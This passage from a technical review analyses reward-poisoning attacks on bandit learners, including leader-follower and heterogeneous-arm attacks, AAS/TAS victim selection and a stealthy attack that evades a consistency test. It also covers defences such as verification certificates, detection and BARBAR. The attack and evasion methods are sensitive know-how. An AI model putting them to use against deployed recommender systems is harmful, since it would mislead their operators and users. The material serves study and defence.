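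In leader-follower systems such as DPE2, the attacker has to attack the leader, since only the leader explores. In the attack by Zuo and colleagues, the attacker alters the leader's rewards until the target arm appears best to the leader. The followers then pull the target arm too, though their own rewards are never altered. Zuo and colleagues show that the leader pulls non-target arms at most (K−1)(α log T / (2Δ0²) + 1) times. The followers pull other arms only at the start, before the leader has told them which arm to use.

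This attack needs much smaller changes than the one on CO-UCB. The leader's averages contain only its own rewards, so the attacker only has to offset one true reward at a time, rather than those of all M agents. If one of the 50 servers is the leader, erasing about half of its purchases of A and B is enough, and every altered reward is a valid 0 or 1. An attacker with access only to a follower achieves nothing, because the leader does the exploring and ignores the followers' rewards.

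### When the agents have different arms

The attack on CO-UCB relies on the agents giving up the non-target arms. When agents have different sets of arms, some may have to keep pulling non-target ones. Zuo and colleagues prove with two small examples that an attack can then require linear cost.

In the first case, server 1 can show A, B and C, but server 2 can show only A and B. The attacker wants server 1 to show C. Server 2 sends server 1 the true results for A and B, and the attacker must keep offsetting them for a million rounds, or server 1 will learn that A and B sell better. Even if server 2 shows only B, whose sales rate is closest to C's, the attacker has to offset a difference of 0.08 purchases per visitor, or about 80,000 purchases over a million visitors. Raising C's apparent sales does not help, because the attacker would have to do it across the roughly one million times server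 1 is supposed to show C.

A more modest aim is to make every agent suffer linear regret, whichever inferior arm it pulls. The second example shows that this too can require too much manipulation. Server 1 can show A and B, and server 2 can show B and C. To harm server 1, the attacker makes A look bad, so that server 1 shows B. To harm server 2, it has to make B look bad, but server 1 now shows B to nearly every visitor and sends server 2 a steady supply of accurate results. If the attacker suppresses those results, B's average falls at server 1 as well, and the attacker has to suppress both A and B. Server 1 must still show one of them in every round, so the attacker has to keep altering results.

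The attacker has no low-cost attack here because part of the system keeps producing true rewards for an arm that the attacker needs to suppress. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) proves a related limit for a single learner in a linear Markov decision process, which extends the linear bandit to a learner that moves through a series of states. The paper tests whether an attack is possible by solving an optimisation problem. If the optimum is negative, no attack of sublinear cost can make the algorithm LSVI-UCB follow the attacker's target behaviour in nearly all episodes.

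### Choosing which agents to harm

Zuo and colleagues therefore ask instead how many agents an attacker can mislead at sublinear cost. The attacker misleads an agent by suppressing its best arm, which works only if the agent has another arm that the attacker can leave alone. Two agents conflict if removing both of their best arms leaves at least one of them with no arms. In the second example, server 1 has only A and B, the best arms of servers 1 and 2, so the two servers conflict. If server 1 could also show C, they would not conflict.

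Finding the largest set of agents that the attacker can mislead together is a difficult combinatorial problem. Zuo and colleagues use a greedy method called Affected Agents Selection (AAS):

1. Group the agents by their best arm and sort the groups from largest to smallest.
2. Take the groups in that order. For each, check whether every agent in it, and every agent already selected, would still have an arm left if the attacker also suppressed this group's best arm.
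3. If so, add the group to the selected agents and its best arm to the suppressed arms. Otherwise, skip the group.

The stated guarantee for AAS is that it always selects at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible number of agents. This fails in a small case with five arms, numbered from best to worst. Three agents have the arm sets {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,4}. Two more agents have {2,5}, two have {3,5} and two have {4,5}. AAS first selects the three agents whose best arm is 1. It then has to skip the other groups, because suppressing arm 2, 3 or 4 would leave one of the selected agents with no usable arm. Without the first group, it could have selected the other six agents, all of whom can move to arm 5. AAS therefore selects only half of the maximum.

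The proof uses a standard result about greedy selection that applies when the only restriction is on how many groups one may choose, but here one choice can also rule out several others. In larger versions of the same example, AAS selects an arbitrarily small share of the maximum. AAS is still a reasonable rule of thumb, and the bounds on how much an attacker must change rewards to mislead the selected agents do not depend on the 63% guarantee.

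### Choosing which agents to attack

The attacker does not need to alter the rewards of every agent it wants to mislead. For each suppressed arm, a procedure called Target Agents Selection (TAS) picks one agent from the selected agents for whom that arm is best. It picks the agent with the worst fallback, meaning the best arm that agent has left after the suppression.

Suppose server 1 can show A and C, server 2 can show A and B, and the attacker suppresses A. Server 1 then falls back on C, at 20%, and server 2 on B, at 28%. TAS picks server 1 as the one whose rewards the attacker will control. As A's uncertainty bonus slowly grows, server 1 will try A again before server 2 does, because C is less attractive than B. The attacker can then correct A's average at once. If the attacker controlled server 2's rewards instead, server 1 would return to A and broadcast true results that the attacker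 could not alter. A's pooled average would recover, and the attacker would later have to offset all of those results.

The complete attack, called Oracle Attack, runs AAS and TAS and then alters the rewards of the chosen agents whenever they pull a suppressed arm. It keeps the average of each suppressed arm below

m(a′) − 2β(n(a′)) − Δ0

for every arm a′ that it leaves alone. Despite the name, the attacker needs to know only the ranking of the arms and not their average rewards. After an initial period, only the attacked agents still return to the suppressed arms, and they do so O(log T) times per arm. The cost is of order K₀ log T, where K₀ is the number of suppressed arms, however many agents the attack misleads.

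### Learning the ranking before attacking

An attacker who does not know the ranking can use the agents to find it. In the first stage of the Learning-Then-Attack strategy (LTA), the attacker raises the rewards of arms that the agents have not yet pulled often enough, which makes UCB choose them. It records the true rewards for itself. Once an arm has reached

L = 2 log(2K/δ) / Δ²

pulls, where Δ is the smallest gap, the attacker cancels its earlier changes so that the arm's average is accurate again. When all arms have reached L pulls, it knows the ranking with high probability and starts the Oracle Attack.

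With 20 arms, a smallest gap of 0.1 and δ = 0.1, L is about 1,200, so the first stage needs 24,000 useful pulls. This stage takes up to 24,000 rounds if only one attacked agent can pull each arm, and fewer if several can. Zuo and colleagues show that the attack cost remains of order K log T as long as, for each arm, a fixed share of all agents are both under attack and able to pull it. If only one attacked agent can pull each arm, the bound on the first stage's attack cost is M times as large. The attacker must know the smallest gap, or a lower bound on it, before starting.

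A system operator can use the same technique for a benign purpose. *Reward Teaching for Federated Multi-armed Bandits* (Shi, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) considers a server that tries to steer its clients to the arm with the best average reward over all clients, while each client maximises its own rewards. One example is a shopping platform that adjusts sellers' bonuses to promote healthier or more environmentally friendly goods. The server cannot change the clients' algorithms, so it changes the rewards they receive, always within the valid range. Unlike most attackers, it has no target arm at the start. The paper's first method, like LTA, encourages exploration until it has found the best arm and then discourages the others. When the clients run UCB or ε-greedy, both the regret and the total adjustment are logarithmic in T. An improved method eliminates arms one by one as it learns. The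 clients do not know about the adjustments, and the approach differs from an attack only in whose interests the chosen arm serves.

### The experiment with different arm sets

Zuo and colleagues tested their strategies on 20 agents and 20 arms, with five arms per agent, over 100,000 rounds. They drew the average rewards at random between 0 and 5 and added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. CO-UCB used α = 10 and the attacker used a margin of 0.05. They ran Oracle Attack and LTA, each with and without AAS, as well as CO-UCB without an attack, and repeated every run ten times.

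Both strategies caused the highest average regret when they used AAS to choose the victims. Without AAS, regret still grew linearly, but more slowly, because fewer agents were affected. The average attack cost per round fell towards zero in all cases, though LTA's was higher at first because of its learning stage.

The results are better than the theorem guarantees for these settings. The guarantee for Oracle Attack begins only after a number of rounds that depends on α / Δ0² = 4,000 and on how many of an attacked agent's arms are suppressed. With one suppressed arm, this number is more than 42,000, and with three it exceeds the 100,000 rounds of the experiment. The attack may therefore work much sooner than has been proved. However, the experiment favoured the attacker, because the rewards were artificial, with little noise and no limit on the size of a change.

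For agents with different arms, Zuo and colleagues analyse only CO-UCB, though they expect the approach to extend to other UCB-based algorithms. They leave open how to attack systems in which agents interfere with each other when they pull the same arm. They offer no defence, but Ghaffari and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, later designed one for agents with different arms.

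### How cheap an attack can be

In *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, Shiliang Zuo (2020) proved a lower bound on the attack cost for a single learner: an attacker needs a total change of at least order Δ + σ√log T to make UCB pull the worse of two arms nearly always. Three years later, Jinhang Zuo and colleagues said in their multi-agent study that no lower bound was known even for a single learner, so they could not tell whether their attack costs were as low as possible. Yet they adapted one of the 2020 proofs for their two examples of linear cost.

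The reason for the bound is that the attacker must overcome both the gap and the uncertainty bonus of the better arm. If the learner has pulled that arm n times, its average has to fall by at least about Δ + σ√(log T / n), apart from constants. Lowering an average of n rewards by this amount takes a total change of

nΔ + σ√(n log T),

which is smallest when n = 1. The cheapest attack therefore makes the learner give up the arm after very few pulls.

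Shiliang Zuo also gives an attack that nearly reaches the bound without knowing T. It replaces the fixed margin for each non-target arm with one that grows by 10% each time the learner pulls that arm, which soon outweighs any uncertainty bonus. Over a million rounds, the learner pulls each non-target arm at most 14 times. The total change to the rewards is of order Kσ√log T plus the sum of the gaps, up to factors of log log T. The lower bound for attacks on ε-greedy is higher, at order Δ log T, and the attack by Jun and colleagues matches it. Because ε-greedy explores at random, it tries the better arm about log T times whatever it has observed, and the attacker has to hide the gap each time.

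A single learner is the special case M = 1, so in general no attack on CO-UCB can succeed with a total change to rewards that grows more slowly than √log T. For agents with identical arms, the multi-agent attack's total change grows as log T, which leaves a gap. A growing margin might close it, but neither paper examines this. For agents with different arms, the two examples above show that some aims cannot be achieved with a total change sublinear in T.

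These attacks need little total change only because the attacker can change any single reward without limit. To remove an arm from consideration after a single pull in a million rounds, the attacker would have to lower one reward by about 11σ, or more than five purchases in the shop. Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, study an attacker who must keep every reward between 0 and 1. The learner's algorithm is built for rewards that may change arbitrarily over time, and the attacker knows only how fast its regret grows. If the regret is of order √T and the target's reward always stays a fixed distance above 0, the attacker sets all other rewards to 0, and the total change is at most of order √T. If the target's reward can be 0, the attacker must also raise it slightly to make the target look better than the other arms, and the total change increases to order T^(3/4).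 Ma and Zhou prove that no attack can succeed with a smaller order of total change without knowing more about the algorithm.

The newest matching bounds concern fake records. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, the attacker can add valid records to a UCB learner's initial data but has no access once the learner starts. The cost is the number of records. If the target's average is well above the lowest valid reward, order K log T records are enough. For a target close to that minimum, the attacker must make it look better by some amount ρ and keep it there while up to T true rewards dilute the false ones. This takes about ρT favourable records. Each rival also needs about log T / ρ² unfavourable records, so that its uncertainty bonus falls below ρ. Up to constants, the total is

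ρT + K log T / ρ².

The best choice of ρ gives a cost of order T^(2/3) × (K log T)^(1/3), and the paper proves that no successful attack of this type can have a cost of lower order. With this ρ, two thirds of the fake records promote the target and one third count against its rivals. Because ρ shrinks as T grows, the attacker can keep the cost sublinear, unlike one who raises the target's reward by a fixed amount in every round.

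A test of the attack on film ratings used *Glitter*, which had only 11 positive ratings out of 669, as the target and the most frequently rated films as its rivals. UCB chose *Glitter* in every round after the launch. For ten films and a million rounds, the leading term of the formula for the number of fake ratings needed is about 124,000. An attack that only lowered the other films' ratings, and could act throughout the run, required more manipulation and still left UCB choosing other films in nearly half of the rounds.

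## How sharing spreads corrupted rewards, and what checking them restores

Shi argues that the damage from an altered reward depends on the form in which agents share their data. According to Shi, when M agents exchange raw samples, a corruption budget of C acts like a budget of MC, but it acts only like C when they exchange synchronised summaries or recommendations. A shop with 50 servers could therefore cut the effective corruption budget by a factor of 50 by adding up its rewards before sending them.

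### Counting the copies of a reward

Shi uses the word estimator for a set of averages from which agents choose their arms. The multiplicity of an observation is the number of estimators that include it, and the effective corruption is

sum over all agents i and rounds t of (multiplicity of the observation) × (size of the change).

When agents share raw samples, each agent adds every sample to its own dataset. Shi counts this as M estimators, so every observation has multiplicity M and the effective corruption can reach MC. When agents share summaries, they combine them into one set of global totals, which Shi counts as a single estimator. When agents share recommendations, only the agent that observed a reward uses it. With either summaries or recommendations, the multiplicity is 1 and the effective corruption is at most C.

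The agents in this model observe d measures at once, such as delay, reliability and energy use, and combine them into one score. The score never falls when a measure rises, and it changes by at most L times the largest change in any measure. (For an ordinary single reward, d and L are both 1.) Each estimator runs UCB with the confidence radius

√(log(2dKMT/δ) / (2n(a))) + E(a) / n(a),

where n(a) is the number of observations of arm a in the estimator, E(a) is the effective corruption of that arm's rewards, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. An agent pulls an inferior arm only while the arm's gap is at most 2L times its radius. By adding up the radii over all MT pulls, Shi obtains a bound on total regret of order

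L × (√(KMT log(2dKMT/δ)) + E log(1 + MT)),

where E is the total effective corruption. A second theorem gives a lower bound of order √(KMT) + MC for agents that append raw samples. If it held, the factor M would be unavoidable for them.

### Two servers and one altered reward

We can test the claim with a small example. Two servers each show product A once, and both visitors buy it. The adversary erases the purchase at server 1, and the servers then share their data.

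| | Raw samples | Summaries | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1's record for A | 1 sale in 2 showings | 1 sale in 2 showings | 0 sales in 1 showing |
| Server 2's record for A | 1 sale in 2 showings | 1 sale in 2 showings | 1 sale in 1 showing |
| Error in the two averages | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 0 |
| Effective corruption according to Shi | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Sharing raw samples gives the servers the same counts and averages as sharing summaries. This holds for any number of agents, provided that every message arrives in every round. Agents that append raw samples then hold M copies of the same data, and agents that share summaries likewise hold M copies of the global totals. Shi counts the copies of the raw data but not the copies of the totals.

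The errors in each column of the table add up to 1. Pooling spreads an altered reward to more agents but reduces its effect on each agent's average, because that average includes more observations.

### What the proofs establish

The factor M enters Shi's upper bound in the lemma about the accuracy of the averages. An average counts each reward only once, so its bias is at most C/n(a). The proof replaces this count of 1 with the multiplicity M, which gives a valid bound that is M times too large. Without that step, the bound for sharing raw samples has the same corruption term as the bound for sharing summaries. The only extra term is of order KM, which appears in both bounds because many agents may pull a new arm in the same round.

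The proof of the lower bound contains an error. It uses two arms whose average rewards differ by C/(8T), and an adversary that hides the difference by lowering the better arm's rewards. Each pull of that arm uses C/(8T) of the adversary's budget on average. All agents together may pull it up to MT times, so the adversary may need MC/8, not the C/8 stated in the proof. With 50 servers, MC/8 is about six times the budget. If the gap is small enough for the adversary to hide within its budget, the argument gives regret of order C, the same as the known lower bound for any form of sharing. The argument also never uses the fact that agents append raw samples, so if it were correct, it would apply to summaries as well and contradict Shi's own upper bound for them.

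The M-fold gap between sharing raw samples and sharing synchronised summaries therefore does not hold. In Shi's simulations, with 20 arms and 5, 10 or 20 agents, the regret due to corruption did rise roughly in proportion to the number of agents, M, when agents shared raw samples. This is probably because those agents used a confidence radius with an unnecessary factor of M and so explored too much, since agents with the same counts and averages make the same choices unless their confidence radii differ.

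The bound for summaries needs a correction too. Shi's adversary sees each pull before it acts, and Wang, Zuo and colleagues proved that such an adversary can cause regret of order KC even when the learner knows C. Shi's bound has no factor K in its corruption term because the radius includes E(a), the total change the adversary will make to arm a, which no agent could know. Agents that know only the total budget must allow for the whole budget on every arm, which raises the corruption term to order KC log(MT).

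### When sharing does multiply the damage

The loss from corruption can still grow with M if many servers act on an estimate built from only a few servers' data. Suppose one server collects N observations of an arm and the adversary shifts their average by C/N. If all M servers rely on that average for the next N rounds, they can lose about MN × C/N = MC in total. If each server had contributed N observations, the same corruption would have shifted the average by only C/(MN), and the total loss would have been about C.

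The algorithm of Liu and colleagues divides the arms among the agents in this way. The agents share summaries by sending their estimates to a leader, but the proven corruption term is still of order MC. Ghaffari and colleagues let every agent explore all the arms it can pull and broadcast its sums of rewards, which reduces the term to order C when the agents have identical arms. If the agents have different arms, the term is multiplied by M divided by the smallest number of agents that can pull any one arm. With 50 servers and a product that only five of them can show, this factor is 10.

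Recommendations can also be worse than Shi's bound suggests, because the proof uses the whole team's counts even though each agent has only its own observations. With separate counts, the first term of the bound becomes M√(KT), about seven times as large for 50 servers. The corruption term can also grow by a factor of M, because an agent that does not know how the adversary divides its budget has to guard against all of it. For example, with a budget of 1,000, a radius widened by 1,000/n(B) keeps product B, which has a gap of 0.02, under consideration for about 50,000 showings, even if the adversary never acts. Servers that pool their data share those showings and lose 1,000 sales in total, whereas 50 servers with separate data make 50,000 showings each and lose 50,000 sales in total.

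Finally, agents could count a reward more than once. If they forward raw samples through a network and recipients add a sample to their average each time it arrives, an altered reward can outweigh the genuine ones. Labelling each sample with its origin and round would prevent double counting.

### Rewards that the adversary cannot alter

Against a budget of order MT, the agents need some clean data. In the second part of Shi's model, an agent may verify a reward and so observe its true value. It decides whether to verify after choosing an arm and before seeing the reward. The shop could verify a reported visit by checking it against its payment records. Because checks take money or time, the agents may make at most V in total.

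The agents use the verified rewards to compute certificates. If v(a) is the number of verified rewards from arm a, the certificate for a single reward is the interval from m′(a) − ε(a) to m′(a) + ε(a), where m′(a) is the average of the verified rewards alone and

ε(a) = √(log(2KMT/δ) / (2v(a))).

With probability at least 1 − δ, all these intervals contain the true averages throughout the run. An agent attaches the certificate to its recommendation, and recipients ignore the recommendation if the interval is too wide or its lower end is not competitive. Once the lower end of one arm's interval is at least as high as the upper ends of all the others, every agent switches to that arm permanently. An adversary can still trick an agent into recommending a bad arm, but it cannot give that arm a certificate that passes the recipients' checks.

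The switch is certain to happen once every ε(a) is at most Δ/4. The best arm's lower end is then at most Δ/2 below its true average, and every other arm's upper end is at most Δ/2 above its own. This requires

v(a) ≥ 8 log(2KMT/δ) / Δ²

for each arm, or V of order K log(KMT/δ) / Δ² in total. (With several measures, d enters the logarithm and the number is multiplied by L².)

For the shop with three products, 50 servers, a million rounds and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 22.5 and the smallest gap is 0.02. The servers therefore need about 450,000 verified showings of each product, or 1.35 million in total, which is 2.7% of their 50 million visitors, or 27,000 per server. During these showings the shop loses about 54,000 sales by showing inferior products, compared with about 5 million if an attacker makes the servers show the worst product throughout. A server on its own would need 1.1 million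 verified visitors but would have only a million. To divide the work, the servers must make an exception to sharing only recommendations and broadcast each verified reward, so that all of them can compute the same certificates.

The adversary cannot influence the certificates, so it cannot influence which arm the agents finally choose. After the switch they incur no further regret, however large C is. Shi concludes that total regret does not depend on C, but this also requires the agents to verify before making any unverified pulls. The proof assumes that unverified pulls before the switch cause no more regret than they would without corruption, although the agents choose those pulls using rewards that the adversary may have altered. Suppose the servers verify only one visitor in 20, spread over the run. They then reach the required number after 27 million visitors, and by that point a powerful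 attacker could have steered the 25.7 million unverified visitors to the worst product, losing up to 2.6 million sales. If all servers instead verify every visitor for the first 27,000 rounds, there are no unverified pulls before the switch, and the regret is at most V times the largest gap.

### How many checks a single learner needs

The main idea appeared earlier than Shi's paper, in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021). Rangi, Xu and colleagues studied one learner and an attacker who sees each pull and can change any number of rewards. Their algorithm Secure-ETC verifies every reward until it has identified the best arm with confidence 1 − 1/T, then pulls that arm without looking at further rewards. The expected number of verifications is of order log T / Δ(a)², summed over the inferior arms, and the expected regret is of the usual logarithmic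 order. Because exploration might in rare cases last until the end, they also designed Secure-UCB, which mixes exploring and exploiting and has guarantees of the same order.

These guarantees use each arm's own gap, whereas Shi's requirement applies the smallest gap to all K arms. In the shop, if the servers stop verifying the worst product as soon as its certificate falls below A's, they need to show it only 18,000 times, and the loss falls from 54,000 sales to about 11,000.

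Rangi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can restore logarithmic regret if its number of verifications grows more slowly than log T. The attacker faces a similar limit when rewards must lie between 0 and 1. For large enough t, UCB pulls every arm at least log(t/2) times by round t, whatever rewards it observes, so an attacker whose total change to the rewards grows more slowly than log T cannot force linear regret.

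All of this assumes that the learner can keep verifying until the answer is clear. If V is fixed in advance, some problems have gaps too small to detect with V clean rewards. Against an unlimited attacker, the regret on such problems is at least of order T√(K/V). For three products, a million rounds and 10,000 verifications, this is about 17,000, ignoring a constant factor. The sum of regret and verifications is then at least of order T^(2/3).

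If the attacker has a budget C and must act before it sees which arm is pulled, the learner can combine verified and unverified rewards. Secure-BARBAR, also by Rangi and colleagues, verifies the first V/K pulls of each arm. In each later epoch it uses the average of all rewards, but clips this average if it is too far from the verified one. The corruption term is of order K × min(C, T√(K/V)), up to logarithmic factors. With the same numbers, the checks improve the guarantee only for budgets above about 17,000. Rangi and colleagues leave open whether a limited number of checks can help as much when the attacker sees the pull and the learner does not know C.

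### Looking for signs of manipulation

A less demanding approach is to examine the rewards themselves, since an attack may leave a pattern that chance would not produce. Wang, Wang and Wang, in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), propose a test that needs no clean data. After each pull of an arm, the learner records the interval from m − β(n) to m + β(n), where n is the number of times it has pulled that arm, m is the arm's average reward so far, and β is the confidence radius that Jun and colleagues use in their attack. Without an attack, the arm's true average lies in all of these intervals with high probability, so the learner raises an alarm if an arm's intervals no longer share a point. The probability of a false alarm is at most δ over the whole run.

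Suppose a server has shown product A 1,000 times with a sales rate of 30%. With δ = 0.05, the interval runs from about 20% to 40%. If an attacker lowers the overall rate to 15% by the 10,000th showing, the new interval runs from about 12% to 18%, and the server raises the alarm. The attack by Jun and colleagues is easy to detect this way because it subtracts varying amounts, which shifts an arm's average more than chance would explain. In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, the test detected it quickly.

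An attacker who knows about the test can evade it by subtracting the same amount from every reward of an arm, starting with the first, so that they look like uncorrupted rewards from a worse arm. Wang and colleagues' stealthy attack does this for every non-target arm except the one the learner pulls first. The attacker has to pass on that arm's first reward before seeing any other arm's, and if rewards have no known range, it cannot tell how much to subtract. After that, it keeps the arm's average as low as it can without being detected, which is about β(1) below the first reward.

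The outcome depends on how far the first observed reward exceeds the target's true average. If the difference is more than β(1), the first arm still looks better than the target even at the lowest permitted level, so an attacker that stays undetected fails against UCB or needs a total change that grows linearly with T. If the difference is less than β(1), the stealthy attack succeeds with high probability, and the total change is of order log T. With 10 arms and rewards that have a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the simulations, β(1) is about 0.36. The threshold does not apply to every learner, because Wang and colleagues construct algorithms with logarithmic regret against which a stealthy attack almost always succeeds.

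In the shop the attacker always wins, because rewards are 0 or 1 and β(1) is about 1.6, so the first reward can never exceed the target's average by enough to stop the attack. The attacker can also use a simpler method, proposed by Rangi and colleagues, and set every non-target reward to 0. The average of those rewards then stays at 0, so the test never detects this attack. Even when the test does detect an attack, the learner still has to decide what to do with the data, which Wang and colleagues do not address.

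### Comparing agents with one another

Several agents can also compare their records for the same arm, which would help against an attacker who reaches only some of them. If that attacker can only erase purchases, it must corrupt at least 17 of the 50 servers to bring A's pooled sales rate below 20%, and those servers would then report no sales of A. Each of their records would pass the test for a stable average. But at a true rate of 30%, an honest server has only about a 1 in 44,000 chance of making no sale in 30 showings, so comparing the corrupted servers' records with those of the other 33 would expose the corruption almost at once.

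A suspected agent's own data should not affect the standard by which the others judge it. *COBRA* (2025) follows this principle in a leave-one-out test for a related problem, in which agents exaggerate the features of the arms they offer. The learner uses all the other agents' data to estimate what the suspect's offers should have earned, then compares a cautious version of this estimate with a generous estimate based on the rewards those offers actually earned. If several agents cheat together, however, the other agents' data is no longer a reliable standard.

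Comparison is also harder when agents differ for legitimate reasons. In *Online Corrupted User Detection and Regret Minimization*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) consider a recommender system that groups users with similar tastes. Their detector, OCCUD, flags a user whose ratings imply preferences too far from a robust estimate of the group's preferences. Once the groups are correct, a flagged user is corrupt with high probability, but the detector is not guaranteed to find every corrupt user. It also needs an upper limit on C.

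In their tests, corrupt users reversed their feedback during the first 20,000 of a million rounds. The researchers measured how often the detector ranked a random corrupt user as more suspicious than a random honest one, where guessing would score 0.5. On artificial data with 1,000 users, the score was only 0.60 after 200,000 rounds, long after the manipulation had ended, and 0.86 at the end. On data from the review site Yelp, where 31% of users were corrupt, the final score was 0.63. Such detection may help exclude repeat offenders, but it comes too late to prevent the first losses. Agents can also use the comparison without identifying who is corrupt, as Hu and colleagues do when they discard the highest and lowest of the neighbours' averages.

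If an attacker erases half of A's purchases at every server, all 50 servers report a steady rate of 15%. Neither the test for a stable average nor a comparison between servers can detect that the true rate is 30%. But about 330 verified showings of A are enough to rule out a true rate of 15% with 95% confidence, far fewer than the 450,000 per product needed to certify that A is the best.

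## Limiting the damage of a fixed corruption budget

If no reward can be verified, agents have to learn from data that an adversary may have altered. They can still limit their losses if the adversary changes the rewards by at most C in total, even if they do not know C.

With plain arm elimination, a small corruption budget can cause a large loss. Suppose a server shows products A, B and C in turn. At first an adversary erases every purchase of A and B and reports a purchase every time C is shown. After 111 showings of each product, the averages are 0, 0 and 1, and with a million rounds the confidence radius has just fallen below one half. The upper bounds of A and B are now below C's lower bound, so the server drops both for good. The adversary has changed about 150 rewards, and the server loses about 100,000 sales. If 50 servers pool their rewards, about 200 changes are enough, and the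 loss is about 5 million sales.

Lykouris and colleagues protect elimination by running several copies of it, called layers. In each round the agent picks layer ℓ with probability of about 1/2^ℓ, and only that layer is updated with the reward. With a corruption budget of 1,000, layer 10 receives about one unit of corruption on average, because the agent uses it in about one round in 1,000. A slightly wider confidence radius is enough to absorb that corruption. When a slower layer, meaning one the agent picks less often, drops an arm, all faster layers drop it too. If an adversary has caused a fast layer to keep only a bad arm, that layer eventually has no arms left, and the agent uses an arm from a slower layer instead.

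For any budget, some layer is slow enough to withstand the corruption, so the agent does not need to know the budget C. But slow layers take a long time to learn. Layer 10, which is used in one round in 1,000, would have to show product C about 11,000 times before dropping it, and this would take more than 11 million visitors. The regret bound therefore multiplies the usual regret by the budget. It is of order KC times the sum of 1/Δ(a) over the inferior arms, up to logarithmic factors.

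### Giving bad arms another chance

Gupta and colleagues turned this product into a sum. Their algorithm BARBAR, short for "Bad Arms get Recourse", never drops an arm. It keeps an estimate G(a) of each arm's gap, which starts at 1, and works in epochs. In epoch s, the agent

1. plans n(a) = λ/G(a)² pulls of each arm, which add up to the epoch's length N;
2. picks an arm at random in each of the N rounds, choosing arm a with probability n(a)/N;
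3. divides the total reward it collected from arm a in this epoch by n(a), which gives the average m(a);
4. finds the highest value of m(a) − G(a)/16 over all arms and calls it m*;
5. sets the new G(a) to m* − m(a), or to 1/2^s if that is larger, and discards the epoch's rewards.

The constant λ is 1,024 times a logarithm, which makes each average accurate to within G(a)/16 if there is no corruption. An arm that appears much worse than the best arm needs only a rough estimate, so it gets few pulls.

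In the shop, the lowest gap estimate the agent can have after seven epochs is 1/128, or about 0.008. Without corruption, the estimated gaps of products A, B and C are then about 0.008, 0.02 and 0.10, so in the next epoch the agent shows A to about 86% of visitors, B to 13% and C to 0.5%. That 0.5% is the "recourse", because if the adversary has made a good product look bad, the agent still collects enough new rewards from it to notice.

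When nobody attacks, BARBAR has higher regret than UCB because it keeps exploring. Product C is shown about 100λ times in every late epoch, which loses about 10λ sales each time. With up to log₂ T epochs, the regret from an inferior arm is of order log²T/Δ(a), compared with log T/Δ(a) for UCB. The constant is also large. For three products, a million rounds and a failure probability of 0.05, λ is about 9,400, and a single server would show all three products equally often for the whole million rounds.

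### What one corrupted epoch does

An example from Gupta and colleagues shows how much damage an adversary can do. One arm always gives a reward of 1, and the others always give 0. With ten arms and no corruption, epoch 5 contains 256λ pulls of the good arm and about λ pulls of each other arm. If the adversary sets the good arm's reward to 0 throughout this epoch, all ten averages are 0 and all gap estimates fall to the minimum of 1/32. This takes a budget of about 265λ.

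| Epoch | Pulls of the good arm | Pulls of each other arm | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (corrupted) | 256λ | λ | 9λ |
| 6 | 1,024λ | 1,024λ | 9,216λ |
| 7 | 4,096λ | λ | 9λ |

The agent loses about 35 times the budget in epoch 6. But the rewards it collects during that epoch are accurate, so it returns to its normal plan in epoch 7.

Most of the loss comes from the length of epoch 6. The epoch would have lasted about 1,030λ rounds without corruption, but the adversary stretched it to 10,240λ by making every arm look worth exploring. The adversary does less harm with the same budget if it also raises one bad arm's reward to 1. The agent then prefers that arm in epoch 6, but the epoch keeps its normal length, and the regret is only about four times the budget.

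Some of the damage from this second attack lasts beyond epoch 6. The good arm gets only about λ pulls in that epoch, so its new average is less accurate than usual, and the agent may give it fewer pulls than normal in epoch 7. Past corruption can affect an estimate only through the number of pulls behind it. If the adversary uses an amount C_j of its budget in epoch j, the direct error in that epoch's averages is at most 2C_j/N_j, where N_j is the epoch's length. The proof shows that what remains of this error shrinks by a factor of 8 with each later epoch. The number of pulls an arm can get grows only fourfold per epoch, so the bound on the extra regret halves each time. Summed over epochs and arms, the extra regret from corruption is of order KC. The ten-arm example proves that BARBAR cannot do better.

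### Why the adversary has to move first

The bound of 2C_j/N_j holds only if the adversary must choose its changes before the random draw. On average, only a share n(a)/N of the corruption then reaches the total reward of arm a, and dividing by n(a) leaves C_j/N.

To prove this, Gupta and colleagues split the corruption that reaches an average into its expected value and a random deviation. The deviations average out to zero because the adversary fixes each change before the agent draws its arm. If the adversary sees the draw first, it can limit its changes to rounds when the agent picks the targeted arm, and this step of the proof fails. In the plan described above, the server shows product C to about one visitor in 190, so an adversary that sees the draw could shift that product's average about 190 times as far with each unit of its budget.

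An attacker who sees the choice can exploit this by corrupting few rewards. Suppose it erases one in three purchases of A whenever the server shows A, so that A appears to be 0.08 behind B. BARBAR then schedules about 156λ showings of A in each late epoch, and the attacker erases about 16λ purchases. That number stays the same from one epoch to the next, while the number of visitors who see B instead of A quadruples. An attacker that must act before the server chooses would have to prepare the same change in every round, so the amount of corruption it needs would quadruple too.

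BARBAR's guarantee therefore does not cover the attacks of Jun and colleagues or Zuo and colleagues, in which the attacker sees each pull before changing the reward. The multi-agent algorithms that build on BARBAR also assume that the attacker does not see the pull first.

### Dividing the arms among the agents

Liu and colleagues extended the approach to M agents and removed the factor K. One agent, the leader, sorts the arms into active and bad ones. It divides all the arms among the agents, so each explores about K/M of them. It also gives every agent the arm that currently looks best.

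In each epoch, an agent pulls its bad arms with small fixed probabilities and divides the remaining probability equally among its active arms. It then sends its average rewards to the leader, which updates the lists of active and bad arms. A bad arm becomes a candidate for reactivation if its new average is close enough to the best active arm's. For example, an arm that was last active in epoch 3 must come within about 0.07 of it. The leader then keeps the active arms and candidates whose averages are less than a threshold below the best among them. This threshold is 1 in the first epoch and halves each epoch. An adversary must get a bad arm past both tests to reactivate it. Without corruption, the leader almost never reactivates an arm.

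The length of an epoch no longer depends on the observed rewards. If the adversary makes many arms look good, they share a fixed number of rounds, whereas in BARBAR each would lengthen the epoch. For a single agent, the corruption term in the regret falls from KC to C. The rest of the regret is of order K log²T/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap, and can exceed BARBAR's sum over individual gaps.

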